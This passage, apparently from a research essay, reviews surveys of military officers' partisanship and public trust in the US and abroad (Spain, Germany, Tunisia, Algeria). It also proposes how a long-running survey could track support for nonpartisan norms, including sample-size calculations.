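| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013, under Obama | 9% | 34% |
| 2019, under Trump | 28% | 11% |

One possible explanation is that Democrats saw Trump as a unique threat to democracy and turned to the generals on principle. The researchers doubted this because it does not explain why Republicans moved in the opposite direction. But with only two surveys, they could not tell whether a more conventional Republican president would have produced the same reversal. They predicted that the parties would switch again under Joe Biden.

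The prediction partly failed. For Krebs and Ralston (2021), in *More Deferential but Also More Political*, 913 Americans answered many of the old TISS questions in June 2021. With a Democrat in office, Republicans had a partisan reason to welcome criticism from the generals, but they had become less tolerant of it than in the 1990s:

| Share who agreed | Republicans, 1998–99 | Republicans, 2021 | Democrats, 1998–99 | Democrats, 2021 |
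| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The military may publicly advocate the military policies it thinks best | 89% | 69% | 78% | 71% |
| Service members should not publicly criticize senior civilian officials | 60% | 72% | 68% | 64% |

Bill Clinton, also a Democrat, was president during the first survey, so the president's party can't explain the change. Krebs and Ralston instead point to Republican politicians and commentators, who had begun to attack senior officers as "woke." General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had defended teaching about systemic racism that month. People may want generals to speak out when they expect to agree with what the generals will say, and the president's party is only one clue to whether they will agree.

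Some of the other changes since the 1990s may be due to how the surveys were conducted. The public answered the TISS survey by telephone and the later one online, and people tend to give more emphatic answers to an interviewer than on a screen. This may explain why the share who "strongly" agreed that service members should be free to express political views fell from 55 to 28 percent. It can't easily explain the changed answers about criticizing civilians, because the two parties moved in opposite directions.

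### Confidence in the military since 2018

Gallup asks Americans every year how much confidence they have in various institutions. According to its *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low*, the share of Republicans with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the military rose by 18 points between 2024, when Biden was president, and June 2025, when Trump was. Among Democrats it fell by 21 points. The national figure rose only from 61 to 62 percent. If each party made up 30 percent of the sample and independents' confidence hadn't changed, the two swings would have lowered the national figure by less than one point.

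Most of the officers serving in June 2025 had also been serving a year earlier, so changes in their conduct probably don't explain why confidence in the military rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. Confidence in the police moved the same way, rising 18 points among Republicans and falling 16 among Democrats, even though cities, counties and states run nearly all American police forces and the new president had little control over them. If a change of president can shift opinions of the police that much, it could also account for most of the shift in opinions of the military. Gallup likewise suggests that confidence may depend less on how well an institution performs than on who has power over it.

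Unlike the police, the military takes orders from the president, and Trump had already fired several senior officers by the time of the poll. Some Democrats may have been reacting to that. Any who lost confidence because Trump had fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs were responding to his treatment of officers rather than to the officers' own conduct.

The gap between the parties remained wide in 2026. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 88 percent of Republicans, 61 percent of independents and 42 percent of Democrats had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* ranks this 46-point gap between Republicans and Democrats second, after the 70-point gap on the presidency.

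Democrats' low confidence in the military doesn't seem to extend to people who have served in it. Maese reported in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* that 70 percent of Democrats would trust someone with military experience to perform well in elected office. The comparison is rough because that figure includes people who would trust such a candidate only "a fair amount."

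In a separate survey by the Ronald Reagan Institute, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military fell from 70 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in November 2026 (Seck, 2026, *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*). In 2024, the share had climbed back above half (Shane, 2024, *Trust in the military on the rise, but still below pre-pandemic levels*). It was 49 percent in 2025, and in 2026 it was 58 percent among Republicans and 30 percent among Democrats (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, 2026, *Confidence In U.S. Military Declines Amid Iran Conflict*).

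Gallup's figure combines the top two answers, while the Reagan figure counts only the top one. In Gallup's June 2026 poll, only 35 percent chose the top answer, "a great deal." This difference in counting could explain why Gallup's national figure has stayed between 60 and 64 percent since 2022, even though that seems to contradict the Reagan survey. A drop in someone's confidence from "a great deal" to "quite a lot" doesn't change Gallup's figure, but a similar drop would lower the Reagan one.

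The Reagan survey also took place five months after Gallup's, during a war with Iran. Newsradio WFLA Orlando reported that approval of the war had fallen from 54 percent in June to 45 percent in November.

Trump was president in both 2025 and 2026, so a change of party can't explain the eight-point drop between those years. Chance probably can't either, because with 1,000 respondents in each year it would account for a difference of only about 4 points. The war may be part of the explanation, and so may Trump himself, since 54 percent of respondents said his performance as commander in chief had lowered their confidence in the military. But people are not very reliable about what changed their minds, and someone who never trusted the military might also blame a president they dislike.

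None of these figures measures whether people think the military is partisan. In the 2019 survey, fewer than 10 percent of those who trusted officers said they did so because officers stay out of politics. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) is more relevant. It found that fewer Americans than before were confident that the military could remain above partisan politics. Even this result is evidence about the military's reputation, and respondents might have been thinking of generals who favor a party or of politicians who involve generals in politics.

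### Why Urben blames politicians

Urben holds politicians of both parties chiefly responsible for politicizing the military. In 2000 Dick Cheney, the Republican candidate for vice president, told the troops that they would soon have a commander in chief they could respect. Kamala Harris claimed in a 2024 debate that military leaders had called Trump a disgrace. But Urben considers Trump's conduct in his second term more serious than these attempts to use the military's prestige.

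In his first eight months back in office, Trump fired fifteen senior generals and admirals, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Navy. Urben accepts that a president may choose the officers he wants, but objects that these officers had apparently done nothing wrong and had only carried out the previous president's lawful orders. She calls such a purge unprecedented and argues that it creates a loyalty test for everyone still serving. She also expects it to make officers more reluctant to give a president unwelcome advice.

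She also cites two speeches Trump gave in 2025. In June, he spoke at Fort Bragg, where soldiers cheered partisan lines. In September, he addressed hundreds of generals and admirals at a hastily organized event at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia. In both speeches he attacked his political rivals, repeated his claim that the 2020 election had been stolen, and spoke favorably about sending troops into American cities.

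The officers at Quantico had no obviously neutral way to respond. Applause would have looked partisan, and Urben notes that people can also see senior officers' silence as taking a side. This is a good reason to put most of the blame on the speaker, though it doesn't excuse the soldiers who cheered at Fort Bragg.

Congress has also used officers in partisan disputes. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, began blocking all promotions of generals and admirals to protest a Pentagon policy of reimbursing service members who traveled to another state for an abortion. The block lasted eleven months and delayed the promotions of more than 400 officers. Urben objects that he used officers as props in a fight that had nothing to do with them.

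### The case for the firings

Defenders of the firings can appeal to civilian control, a principle that Urben shares. Unlike generals, the president is elected. A president who could not replace senior officers would have to rely on advisers a rival had chosen, and might reasonably doubt their enthusiasm for a policy they had spent four years opposing. On this view, requiring evidence of misconduct before a president can remove a general would give the military more independence than any democracy should want.

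The other argument is that the firings corrected an earlier political tilt, so leaving the generals in place would not have been neutral. Trump had promised to fire top generals because "you can't have a woke military," and Republicans had complained since at least 2021 that senior officers were taking sides on race. A general might promote diversity because it helps recruiting or because the administration ordered it, but an official training session on systemic racism could look as partisan to a conservative sergeant as the Fort Bragg speech did to a Democrat.

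In *Unmasking the Wolf*, a retired Army officer writing under the pseudonym Agese accuses scholars of inventing norms that only one side ever breaks. The essay is aimed at Peter Feaver, a leader of the TISS project. Agese defends Tuberville's blockade as legitimate oversight of a policy that Tuberville believed had itself politicized the military. The essay doesn't discuss the 2025 firings, but a defender of the firings could make the same argument, since scholars may have discovered a norm against them only when Trump carried them out.

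Agese's historical examples don't fully support the accusation. The essay cites two of them to show that presidents have always criticized generals by name. In the first, Abraham Lincoln joked that he would like to borrow the army if George McClellan wasn't using it, but he said this in a private meeting. In the second, Harry Truman publicly criticized and then dismissed Douglas MacArthur, but MacArthur had openly challenged Truman's policy in Korea. A closer precedent for 2025 would be a president who removed a group of top officers who had obeyed their orders.

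The essay is more persuasive about the people who judge these cases. Feaver signed an open letter in 2016 that called Trump unfit for office, and Agese complains that Feaver should have disclosed this when writing about Trump's treatment of the military. But Feaver has worked for presidents of both parties.

Agese and Urben agree on more than the essay's tone suggests. Agese is alarmed by Feaver's discussion of military "pushback" short of a coup, and argues that officers may advise, obey, refuse illegal orders, resign, or speak out and expect dismissal. Urben also rejects resistance to lawful orders. They mainly disagree about whether politicians have a duty to keep the military out of partisan fights, or only to stay within the law.

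### The older claim that the alarm is overblown

The charge of exaggeration long predates Trump's presidency. In 2003 Hooker called the prevailing criticism of the military "largely inaccurate and badly overwrought." He accepted that about two thirds of senior officers were Republicans but saw little sign that they acted on it. By his account, officers did not organize politically, recruit subordinates to a party or give much money to campaigns. He also objected that critics wrote "the military" when they meant a few senior leaders. Among high school seniors who expected to join the military, the share of Republicans never exceeded 40 percent between 1976 and 1999.

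Hooker was answering critics who thought officers had become too partisan and too powerful, while Urben in 2025 was mainly accusing politicians of politicizing the military. Hooker could be right that most officers behaved properly in 2003, and Urben right about how presidents have treated them since. Their disagreement about officers themselves is easier to test because Hooker's claims are about conduct. Researchers have since found political posts and rude comments on social media, which Hooker could not have considered, but they have not shown that most officers take part.

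### What measurement could settle

Researchers could partly test whether the senior ranks had an earlier political tilt by matching colonels to voter registrations and checking whether Democrats had a better chance of promotion under Biden than under Trump. Kim's study of Twitter found that in 2020 far more generals followed mostly Republican politicians than followed mostly Democratic ones. That is evidence against a Democratic takeover before Biden took office, but it doesn't address a complaint about the diversity policies that officers carried out under him.

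Researchers could also examine whether a president fired officers on political grounds. Suppose ten of the 40 top officers have publicly supported diversity programs, and the president fires six officers, including five of those ten. A random draw of six would include at least five of the ten only about once in 500 times. Chance would be a poor explanation, but researchers would still have to check whether the ten differed in some other way, such as age or the jobs they held.

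But a defender of the firings could fully accept this result and argue that they were meant to remove officers who had supported those programs, because that support was itself political. A critic would see the same result as proof of a purge. More data could not settle how far a president may consider an officer's views when choosing advisers, or whether promoting diversity counts as taking a side.

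Measurement can settle even less about who deserves the most blame. An experiment could show some people a clip of the Quantico speech and others a retired general's endorsement, then compare how partisan each group thinks the military is. That would indicate which did more damage per viewer. It would not establish how much responsibility a president bears for giving a partisan speech, since Directive 1344.10 applies to the soldiers in the audience but not to him.

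## Surveys of officers outside the United States

The main surveys of officers in Spain, Germany, Tunisia and Algeria focus less on party than on values, extremism, coups and orders to repress protesters. Outside the United States, the main worry about officers' politics is often not which of two parties they favor. Spain was a dictatorship under General Franco until the 1970s and had an attempted coup in 1981. The German defense ministry worries about right-wing extremists in uniform. In Tunisia, a former general made himself president in 1987. In Algeria, the army canceled an election in 1992 and then fought a civil war.

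### Spanish generals, politicians and executives

Bueno, Durán and Martínez (2025), in *A Cultural Gap?*, looked for differences among the people who run Spain's defense policy. In 2021 they interviewed 20 generals and admirals, 12 parliamentary spokespeople on defense and 14 defense-industry executives. They then sent an online questionnaire to other members of parliament's defense committees and to the 70 colonels on that winter's course for future generals. All the colonels and 27 percent of those committee members replied, giving 93 questionnaire responses.

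The article covers the values people want in soldiers and in their own children, and their views on military training, prestige, public image and ties to society. It doesn't report which party the officers supported. The question closest to party support was whether the armed forces reflect Spain's political, linguistic and religious diversity.

The generals mostly said yes, but they were thinking of religion, such as Muslim soldiers in Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities in North Africa. Several thought that people who identify with regional nationalism were underrepresented in the forces and would be inconvenient there. Among the politicians, nearly all the conservatives and half the Socialists thought the forces already reflected the country's diversity. The left-wing bloc and the regional nationalists were the most critical of that view.

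An American-style question about party could easily miss this divide. A conservative officer and a Socialist one might both serve without complaint under a government of either big party but distrust one that depended on Basque or Catalan nationalists.

The generals and politicians expressed similar values, except that four of the 12 politicians and none of the 20 generals named being a democrat as a core value for their own child. The question was open-ended, so the generals may have thought of other values first.

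A response rate of 100 percent eliminates nonresponse bias, and no American survey of officers described so far had one. But colonels on a course for promotion to general may not feel free to refuse a questionnaire or to give unexpected answers.

*The Military Profession, Public Trust, and Public Interest* describes an older survey of trust and interest in the officer's profession, conducted in about a dozen European countries in 2004–05. The survey compared young people starting a military career with civilian university students of the same age, and the cultural differences between them seemed significant. Because the cadets had barely begun to serve, most of the gap presumably reflects who chooses to join. The gap is weak evidence about partisanship, though, since a cadet can admire the profession and support any party.

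### Germany's study of its own soldiers

Germany has the largest official study. In 2020, weapons, ammunition and far-right writings turned up on the property of a soldier in the KSK, an elite commando unit. The defense ministry then commissioned the research institute of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, to find out how common extremist attitudes were. The institute invited more than 20,000 soldiers and civilian employees to answer a questionnaire in late 2022, and 4,313 did. A polling company asked 4,632 members of the public much the same questions.

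Steinbrecher, Biehl and Leonhard (2023), in *Armed Forces in a Democracy*, measured right-wing extremism with 18 statements that German researchers also use in surveys of the public. The statements cover six subjects: support for a right-wing dictatorship, chauvinism, playing down Nazi crimes, xenophobia, antisemitism and social Darwinism. To count as consistently extremist, a respondent had to agree with at least nine statements and at least partly agree with nine others. The results were:

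- 0.4 percent of soldiers;
- 0.8 percent of the Bundeswehr's civilian employees;
- 5.4 percent of the public.

This test is demanding, since a soldier who agreed with eight of the 18 statements and rejected the rest would not count. On the separate subjects, 6.4 percent of soldiers were consistently chauvinist and 3.5 percent consistently xenophobic.

Only 20.5 percent of the soldiers replied. For soldiers as a whole to be as extremist as the public, 6.7 percent of those who didn't reply would have to be extremists, compared with 0.4 percent of those who did. Nonresponse alone probably can't explain the whole difference between soldiers and the public.

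Dishonest answers are the bigger worry. German law requires soldiers to actively defend the democratic order, so an extremist has a strong reason to lie even on an anonymous form. In the interview *Nachgefragt bei Nina Leonhard* (2025), Leonhard recalled that a number of soldiers themselves doubted that people would answer truthfully. A critic quoted by the broadcaster DW pointed out that everyone in the Bundeswehr knew in 2022 that they were under scrutiny. On the other hand, soldiers answered on paper or online, which usually makes embarrassing admissions easier, while the public answered to an interviewer in person. Soldiers are probably less extremist than the public, but I would treat 0.4 percent as a minimum.

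The researchers also asked what soldiers had witnessed. In the previous twelve months, 26.7 percent had noticed at least one incident linked to political extremism, most often right-wing remarks. This is consistent with the 0.4 percent figure because many people can witness the same offender, as with the rude comments in Urben's survey. At that rate, if extremists are spread at random, a company of 100 soldiers has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one.

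In the survey of the public, people with extremist views were more interested than others in working for the Bundeswehr. If serving soldiers really are less extremist, screening must keep many of these people out, or they lose interest, leave early or change their minds. They may also learn to hide their views. Steinbrecher and colleagues say their study can't provide findings on extremist networks or how people become radicalized. Leonhard could only speculate when asked in 2025 what had changed since 2023.

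The figures cover soldiers of all ranks. Extremist attitudes were somewhat more common among privates and junior noncommissioned officers, so the share among officers is probably lower still.

### Tunisia, with and without an introduction

Tunisian officers have had good reason not to discuss politics, including their party preferences, with strangers. The country's first president barred them from voting and from joining parties. *A Quiet Revolution* (Grewal 2016) recounts that in 1991 the interior ministry announced a nonexistent plot between the military and the Islamist movement Ennahdha, and rounded up, tortured and expelled 244 members of the military.

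In *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia* (2022), the American political scientist Sharan Grewal describes two approaches to the subject. In the first, he interviewed members of an association of retired officers for a year before it let him survey them. In 2016, 72 of its 174 members responded, nearly all of them retired colonels or officers one rank higher. Their membership in the association was reasonable proof that they had served.

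Two years later, Grewal wanted to reach people still in uniform, so he bought advertisements on Facebook. The company, which sorts users by apparent interests, showed his invitation to some of the 440,000 Tunisians it had classed as interested in the military. In a month, 1,609 people completed the survey. Of these, 253 said they had military experience, including 144 who said they were still serving, but Grewal could not verify these claims.

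In the first survey, 17 percent of the retired officers thought soldiers and officers should have the right to vote. In the second, conducted online, about 32 percent thought it appropriate for someone in the military to vote. The difference doesn't show that opinion changed, because the second group was younger and lower in rank, the question was different, and parliament had since given the military a vote in local elections. The online respondents also skipped more questions. On voting, 25 percent gave no answer, compared with at most 3 percent of the retired officers on the equivalent question.

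Grewal was mainly interested in foreign training. In both surveys, people who had trained in the United States were more favorable to military voting than those who had trained in France. Officers mostly had no say in where they trained, which makes it less likely that the more political ones chose the United States. But the second survey included only 28 people with American training and 19 with French.

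### Algeria during the protests

In February 2019 Algerians began weekly mass protests that brought down their president and continued for a year. Nobody knew whether the army would suppress them. An in-person survey was not feasible because the authorities had kept another polling project's local partner under house arrest for more than a year.

In *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, Grewal (2023) again recruited respondents through Facebook, with one advertisement aimed at all adult users and another at users the company linked to the military. Both openly invited people to take an academic survey from Princeton University about Algerian politics. Those who finished could claim phone credit worth less than a dollar. Of the 18,744 people who completed the survey, 3,993 said they were serving or had served in the military.

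He then tried to remove impostors. He asked some respondents whether a sergeant or a corporal ranks higher, and dropped self-described military members who didn't know. He also dropped those who:

- were too young for the rank they claimed;
- said they were both conscripts and officers;
- said they were on active duty but unemployed;
- claimed an officer's commission without a degree;
- claimed to be generals;
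- gave no rank at all.

This left 2,235 people. Only a third were still serving, and 482 were officers, 70 of them majors or above.

The quiz could have let many impostors through. About 72 percent of the self-described military members answered correctly, compared with 37 percent of civilians. If every real soldier knew the answer and impostors did as well as civilians, 44 percent of the group would have to be impostors to produce the 72 percent score. After dropping everyone who answered wrongly, 23 percent of those left would still be impostors. That is close to the worst case, since some real conscripts surely answered wrongly and the other checks would have caught some impostors. Grewal also argues that people had little reason to lie, because civilians received the same reward and posing as a soldier is probably a crime. He thought the most likely impostors were men who had dodged conscription.

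His central question was whether the military would agree or refuse if ordered to repress the protesters. He asked about "the military" rather than respondents' own behavior because a personal answer would have meant admitting either to disobedience or to a willingness to hurt people. About 74 percent of respondents expected the military to refuse and 10.5 percent expected it to agree. The army held back throughout the protests, but it never deployed regular troops against the protesters, so soldiers never had to decide whether to obey such an order.

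The overall figure is also a poor measure of officers' views, because officers made up only about a fifth of the sample. In early results from Brookings' *Surveying protesters and the military amid Algeria's uprising*, 80 percent of the lower ranks supported the protests, compared with 60 percent of senior officers.

### The risks to respondents and protesters

Respondents were answering a foreign survey about politics, in a state that arrested hundreds of protesters that year. Grewal moved them from Facebook to a separate survey site so that Facebook would not learn their answers. Those who wanted the phone credit entered a number on a form kept separate from their answers, and only a third did. These steps protected respondents fairly well from someone who obtained the data, but not from a superior who looked at a soldier's phone.

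The survey could also have affected people who never took it. In one experiment, some respondents read that opposition leaders had called for democratic control of the armed forces. Reading this made officers and noncommissioned officers about 11 percentage points less likely to expect restraint, while the protests were still going on. Grewal replies that the statement was true and already in the Algerian news, that other respondents read statements expected to have the opposite effect, and that such effects usually fade within days. Two university ethics boards approved the design. I find the defense adequate for a few hundred people reading one paragraph, but it would be weaker for a much larger survey.

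### What access makes possible

| | Official institute (Germany) | Academics with cooperation (Spain) | Academic without permission (Algeria) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of service | Certain | Certain | Quiz and consistency checks |
| Who answered | 20.5% of soldiers invited | All 70 colonels on one course, and 20 generals | Whoever clicked on an advertisement |
| Most sensitive subject | Extremist views | Political diversity in the ranks | Refusing orders and past coups |
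| Main reason for doubt | The employer is asking | Small numbers, pressure to take part | Impostors, and no list of who could have answered |

An official institute can survey every rank and compare its respondents with the force as a whole, but it can ask only the questions its ministry allows. The German ministry wanted to know about extremists, but a ministry may be less willing to ask how many officers would refuse its orders. Outside academics who need the military's cooperation face a similar limit. The U.S. Army let Dempsey survey a random sample but did not let him ask about party.

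Grewal could ask whatever he liked, but he couldn't be sure who was answering. This uncertainty affects percentages most. It affects experiments less, because impostors end up in every group in roughly equal numbers, and if they don't react as soldiers do, they usually only make an effect harder to detect. Comparisons between ranks are also less affected, provided that impostors don't claim one rank disproportionately. I would therefore trust the figure of 74 percent less than the finding that a reminder about civilian control changed expectations.

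Neither approach eliminates respondents' fear of being identified. A German soldier may worry that the ministry can trace the survey form, and an Algerian soldier may worry that the police can trace the phone used to respond.

### Why party identification travels badly

Asking officers about their party assumes that they are allowed to have one. France did not let its soldiers vote until 1945 and still bars them from joining parties, while American rules allow both. Grewal therefore treats voting by soldiers as a political norm that Tunisians may have learned in the United States. Under Urben's definition, voting privately does not violate the nonpartisan norm.

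Researchers who ask about party also assume that parties matter most. In Algeria the military had long chosen the president from behind the scenes, so an officer's opinion of the 1992 coup is a better indicator of the risk to an elected government than party affiliation. About 45 percent of Grewal's respondents opposed that coup and 12 percent supported it, and a list experiment gave a similar figure for opposition.

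German soldiers must serve any lawful government, but they may not be neutral about democracy. By 2025 the Alternative for Germany, which the domestic intelligence agency had classified as right-wing extremist, had the second-largest group in parliament. An officer's support for that party could look like an ordinary preference or a breach of duty, and a survey that recorded only the party would not show which. The full German report, *Armee in der Demokratie* (2025), finds that polarized debate has left soldiers less sure whether they may, or even must, take political positions.

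Officers' views on obedience, coups and democracy are easier to compare across countries than their party labels, because every country with an army has to decide who gives it orders. *Does Professionalization Politicize or Depoliticize the Military?* compares the answers of nearly 3,000 self-described military members in Algeria, Egypt and Tunisia to questions about military coups, a military veto over policy, and serving officers as president or defense minister.

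In all three countries, people who described themselves as professional were more supportive of coups than the rest. The word can mislead readers used to American writing, where "professional" often means an officer who stays out of politics.

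## How nonpartisan norms could be monitored over time

Most of the surveys described so far ran only once, or changed their questions or respondents between rounds. To find out whether support for the nonpartisan norm is weakening, researchers would have to ask similar groups of officers the same questions for many years. Researchers at National Defense University once planned something close to this, and the Pentagon runs two regular surveys that could include the questions.

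### Surveys that already exist

Bryant and Swaney meant their 2016–17 survey of officers at the university to be the first of many. They wrote that its true value would come from sampling the same population every year, and that their institute would build a database for academics to use.

The plan only partly worked. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* uses seven waves of survey answers that they collected with Urben between December 2017 and March 2020. But they surveyed the university's own students only in the spring of 2018 and in March 2020, and the article combines all seven waves into one sample, so readers can't see whether the answers changed over time.

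The Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP), the Pentagon office that helps service members vote, is better placed to keep collecting data because federal law requires it to analyze military turnout. After the 2024 election, FVAP sent its *Post-Election Voting Survey* to 90,000 active-duty members drawn at random from personnel records. The sample ranged from privates to colonels and excluded generals and admirals. Respondents reported whether they had registered and voted, how interested they were in the election, and how strongly they preferred a candidate. FVAP did not ask which candidate they preferred or what political conduct they considered proper.

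Only 5,564 people gave usable answers. After adjusting for the sample design, FVAP reports a response rate of 5.6 percent overall, 16.2 percent for majors through colonels, and 7.3 percent for lieutenants and captains. It corrects for these uneven rates by giving more weight to people from groups that rarely answer. Weighting can correct an imbalance in age or rank, but lieutenants who ignore a survey about voting may also care less about elections than those who answer, and weighting by age or rank would not correct for that difference.

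The other regular survey is the Defense Organizational Climate Survey, which informs commanders about morale and misconduct in their units. Senior Marine commanders with at least 50 people must run it between August 1 and November 30 each year, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *2026 Annual Defense Organizational Climate Survey (DEOCS)*. The Department of Defense's *2025 DEOCS Questions by Factor* (2025) lists core questions on teamwork, stress, binge drinking, gun storage, poor leadership, and racial and sexual harassment, but none on politics.

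The Department of Defense's *2025 Defense Organizational Climate Survey (DEOCS)* (2025) could easily include a political question. Several of its existing questions begin "How often does someone from your unit," and a new one could end "try to influence how you vote?" The services and unit leaders can already add their own questions to the core set. The timing would also help, because the Marines' survey window covers the last months of every federal election campaign.

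Officers might not answer climate surveys candidly. Participants log in with an email address, phone number or Defense Department ID number, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *Defense Organizational Climate Survey*. The U.S. Army's *Army seeks candid unit level feedback with newly launched climate survey campaign* described the survey as "100% confidential," but JBSA News (2025), a military base's news site, carried the same announcement with the words "100% anonymous." Confidential means that someone could connect answers to names but promises not to, while anonymous means that nobody can. The log-in makes anonymity hard to believe, and a captain who wants to report a colonel's political remarks has reason to care whether the answers can be traced.

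### A design that could last

A useful series would start with a few questions that never change. The statement that service members should not publicly criticize senior civilian officials is a good candidate, because researchers used it in both the TISS survey and the 2017–20 one. If researchers later find a better wording, they should add it at the end of the questionnaire and run both versions for several waves. They should ask officers not only for their own view but also what their colleagues do and whether a superior would object.

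Before asking whether people voted, FVAP reminds them that many people didn't vote because they were sick, had no time or ran into some other problem. This makes it easier to admit to not voting. A question about political posts could similarly begin by acknowledging that many officers see things online that make them want to respond.

Only the Pentagon has a full list of officers, so it would have to supply the names, but it should not hold the answers. Its personnel office could draw the sample at random and send out the links. A university or research institute would receive the answers with a broad rank group attached and no names, so neither organization could work out who gave which answers.

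Having an outside body keep the data would also protect the series from cancellation and editing. In 2025 the government's personnel agency canceled its annual survey of federal employees, the first interruption since 2002. It cited the cost and a plan to refresh the questions, and said the survey would resume in 2026. Air Force Times' *DOD civilian satisfaction scores drop sharply in independent 2025 survey* (2026) describes an independent survey that filled the gap. To comply with executive orders, the U.S. Air Force's *Additional Guidance for Implementation of Command Climate Assessment Activities* directed staff to withhold any reporting of the climate survey's "DEI or gender ideology elements." An administration that disliked the results on partisanship could withhold them too, so the outside body should commit in advance to publishing on a fixed date.

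A monitoring program should also survey officers who leave. The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank from about 795,000 to 694,000 in little more than a year, and the head of the organization that sponsored the independent survey thought those who left were probably even more demoralized than those who stayed. If many officers who cared about the nonpartisan norm resigned in the same year, measured support would fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

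A second source would be a yearly count of recorded violations of Directive 1344.10, including complaints and informal reprimands as well as punishments. This count would rise if commanders became stricter, even if behavior stayed the same. But the two sources have different flaws, so a change that appears in both is more believable than a change in only one.

### How many officers it takes

Suppose 80 percent of officers support the norm in one wave and 75 percent in a later one. The number of respondents needed in each wave to detect the fall is

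n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. With 0.80 and 0.75, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 officers. Small changes are much more expensive to detect than large ones:

| Support falls from 80% to | Respondents needed in each wave |
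| --- | --- |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,100 |
| 78% | about 6,500 |

An annual survey needs fewer officers in each wave if support declines steadily. For example, six waves of about 780 officers are enough to detect a decline from 80 to 75 percent at one point a year. One bitter election year is also less likely to distort the results of an annual series.

Surveys must invite more officers to make up for nonresponse. At FVAP's response rates, getting 1,100 answers from a random sample of lieutenants through colonels would take about 10,200 invitations. Tracking junior and senior officers separately, with 1,100 answers from each group, would take about 22,000 invitations, or a tenth of all the officers in those ranks.

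Weighting increases the required sample further because it counts some people's answers more than others', which reduces precision. Statisticians call this loss the design effect. In FVAP's survey it was about 2.8 for the question on voting, so the 5,564 answers were only as precise as about 2,000 from a simple random sample. With a design effect of 1.5, which is plausible for a survey of officers alone, the survey would need 1,650 officers instead of 1,100 and about 15,300 invitations instead of 10,200.

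That number is realistic, since the Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP) invited 15,046 commissioned officers to take its survey in 2024 and, judging by its response rates, heard from roughly 1,600. Adding three questions to that survey would be the cheapest way to start. But the Pentagon would then hold the answers, and some service members might stop trusting an office whose job is to help them vote.

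Sending more invitations can't correct the error caused by a change in who responds. Suppose true support for a nonpartisan norm stays at 80 percent, and 16 percent of both supporters and non-supporters respond in the first wave. In the next wave, supporters' response rate drops to 12 percent while non-supporters' stays at 16. The survey will then show 75 percent support, a five-point fall of the size it was designed to detect, although no officer has changed an opinion. The overall response rate would also drop from 16 to 12.8 percent, so the outside body should publish the response rate for every wave and rank group.

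### Permission, and the law on polling troops

The Pentagon may refuse to cooperate with surveys of officers' political attitudes. Paul Gronke, a political scientist who worked on the TISS surveys, wrote in The American Prospect that it would not let anyone sample at random from its personnel list, and would probably resist politically charged questions even if it did. The alternatives he described are poor because ordinary national surveys include few service members and miss those overseas, and voter lists don't reliably identify the service members those surveys miss.

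Gronke was a little too pessimistic. Dempsey and Urben each surveyed random samples of Army officers, and Winkie (2020) reported that West Point had allowed the survey of its cadets. But this permission depends on who is in charge, and an annual series of surveys would need it every year. Congress could solve the problem by requiring the survey, as it required the analysis of military turnout.

Federal law bans polls on service members' choice of candidate, but lawyers disagree about how far the ban reaches. The law defines a poll as a request that "requires or implies the necessity of an answer," and a student article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review* concluded that voluntary surveys are probably legal. *Are surveys of electoral preferences of active-duty military cause for concern?* (2020), a post on a Duke University website, rejects this reading, noting that the ban applies to "whoever"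 conducts a poll and that the Supreme Court mentioned no exception for voluntary polls when it described the law in *Greer v. Spock*. Its author knew of no prosecutions.

Apart from its legal argument, the post argues that a published poll can make the military look as if it has a favorite candidate, and that Americans should not have to wonder what it means for them if the country's most physically powerful institution prefers the candidate they oppose. The poll it discusses, by Military Times in 2020, gave Joe Biden a slight lead among active-duty troops. Pundits cited it widely, although only about 3 percent of the 132,185 subscribers who received it had responded.

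A survey of norms avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't ask about candidates, and the post accepts that the public benefits from knowing what its military thinks on many other subjects. Still, if the results showed that Republican and Democratic officers differed in their support for the norm, politicians would use the figure against the military or each other. The annual survey could leave out party identification, but researchers would then need separate experiments to tell whether officers apply the norm more strictly to the other party than to their own.

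### Answers officers have learned

New generals and admirals attend the Capstone course, whose National Defense University reading list includes Robinson's article on partisan retired officers and a piece by Brooks, Robinson and Urben on such officers' political speech. Those who have done the reading will know which answers to questions about nonpartisan norms are approved.

Officers' tendency to give the approved answer matters less when a survey is repeated than when it is run once. If true support for nonpartisan norms is 70 percent and another 10 percent of officers falsely report support, the survey will show 80 percent. If true support then falls to 65 percent and another 10 percent still misreport, the survey will show 75 percent. Both surveys overstate support by 10 points, but together they correctly show a 5-point drop.

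Comparing survey results over time is misleading if the share of officers giving answers they don't believe changes. A new training program could teach thousands of captains what to say without persuading them, and the results would look like a success. Questions about colleagues help because an officer who has learned to express disapproval of rude posts can still report having seen one. Urben thinks military leaders overestimate how much formal teaching of the norm takes place, so learned answers are probably a bigger problem among generals than among captains.

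### Political data and loyalty tests

Officers now have a reason to worry about who sees their answers. ABC News reported in *Hegseth blocks promotion of several Navy officers to 1-star rank* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blocked the promotions of several Navy officers chosen by a selection board in June 2026. He had also intervened in the Army's latest promotions. Parks (2026) reported in *Democrats ask Hegseth for details about officer removals* that senators had asked Hegseth for his reasons.

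In November, Senate Democrats wanted to know why Pentagon staff had been told to search the internet for the political histories of officers already chosen for promotion, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth's mysterious internet searches spark Senate demand for answers* (2026). News Made Clear's *Democratic senators seek answers from Hegseth on blocked military promotions* (2026) reported that Mark Kelly and seven other Democrats also asked what criteria the department had used.

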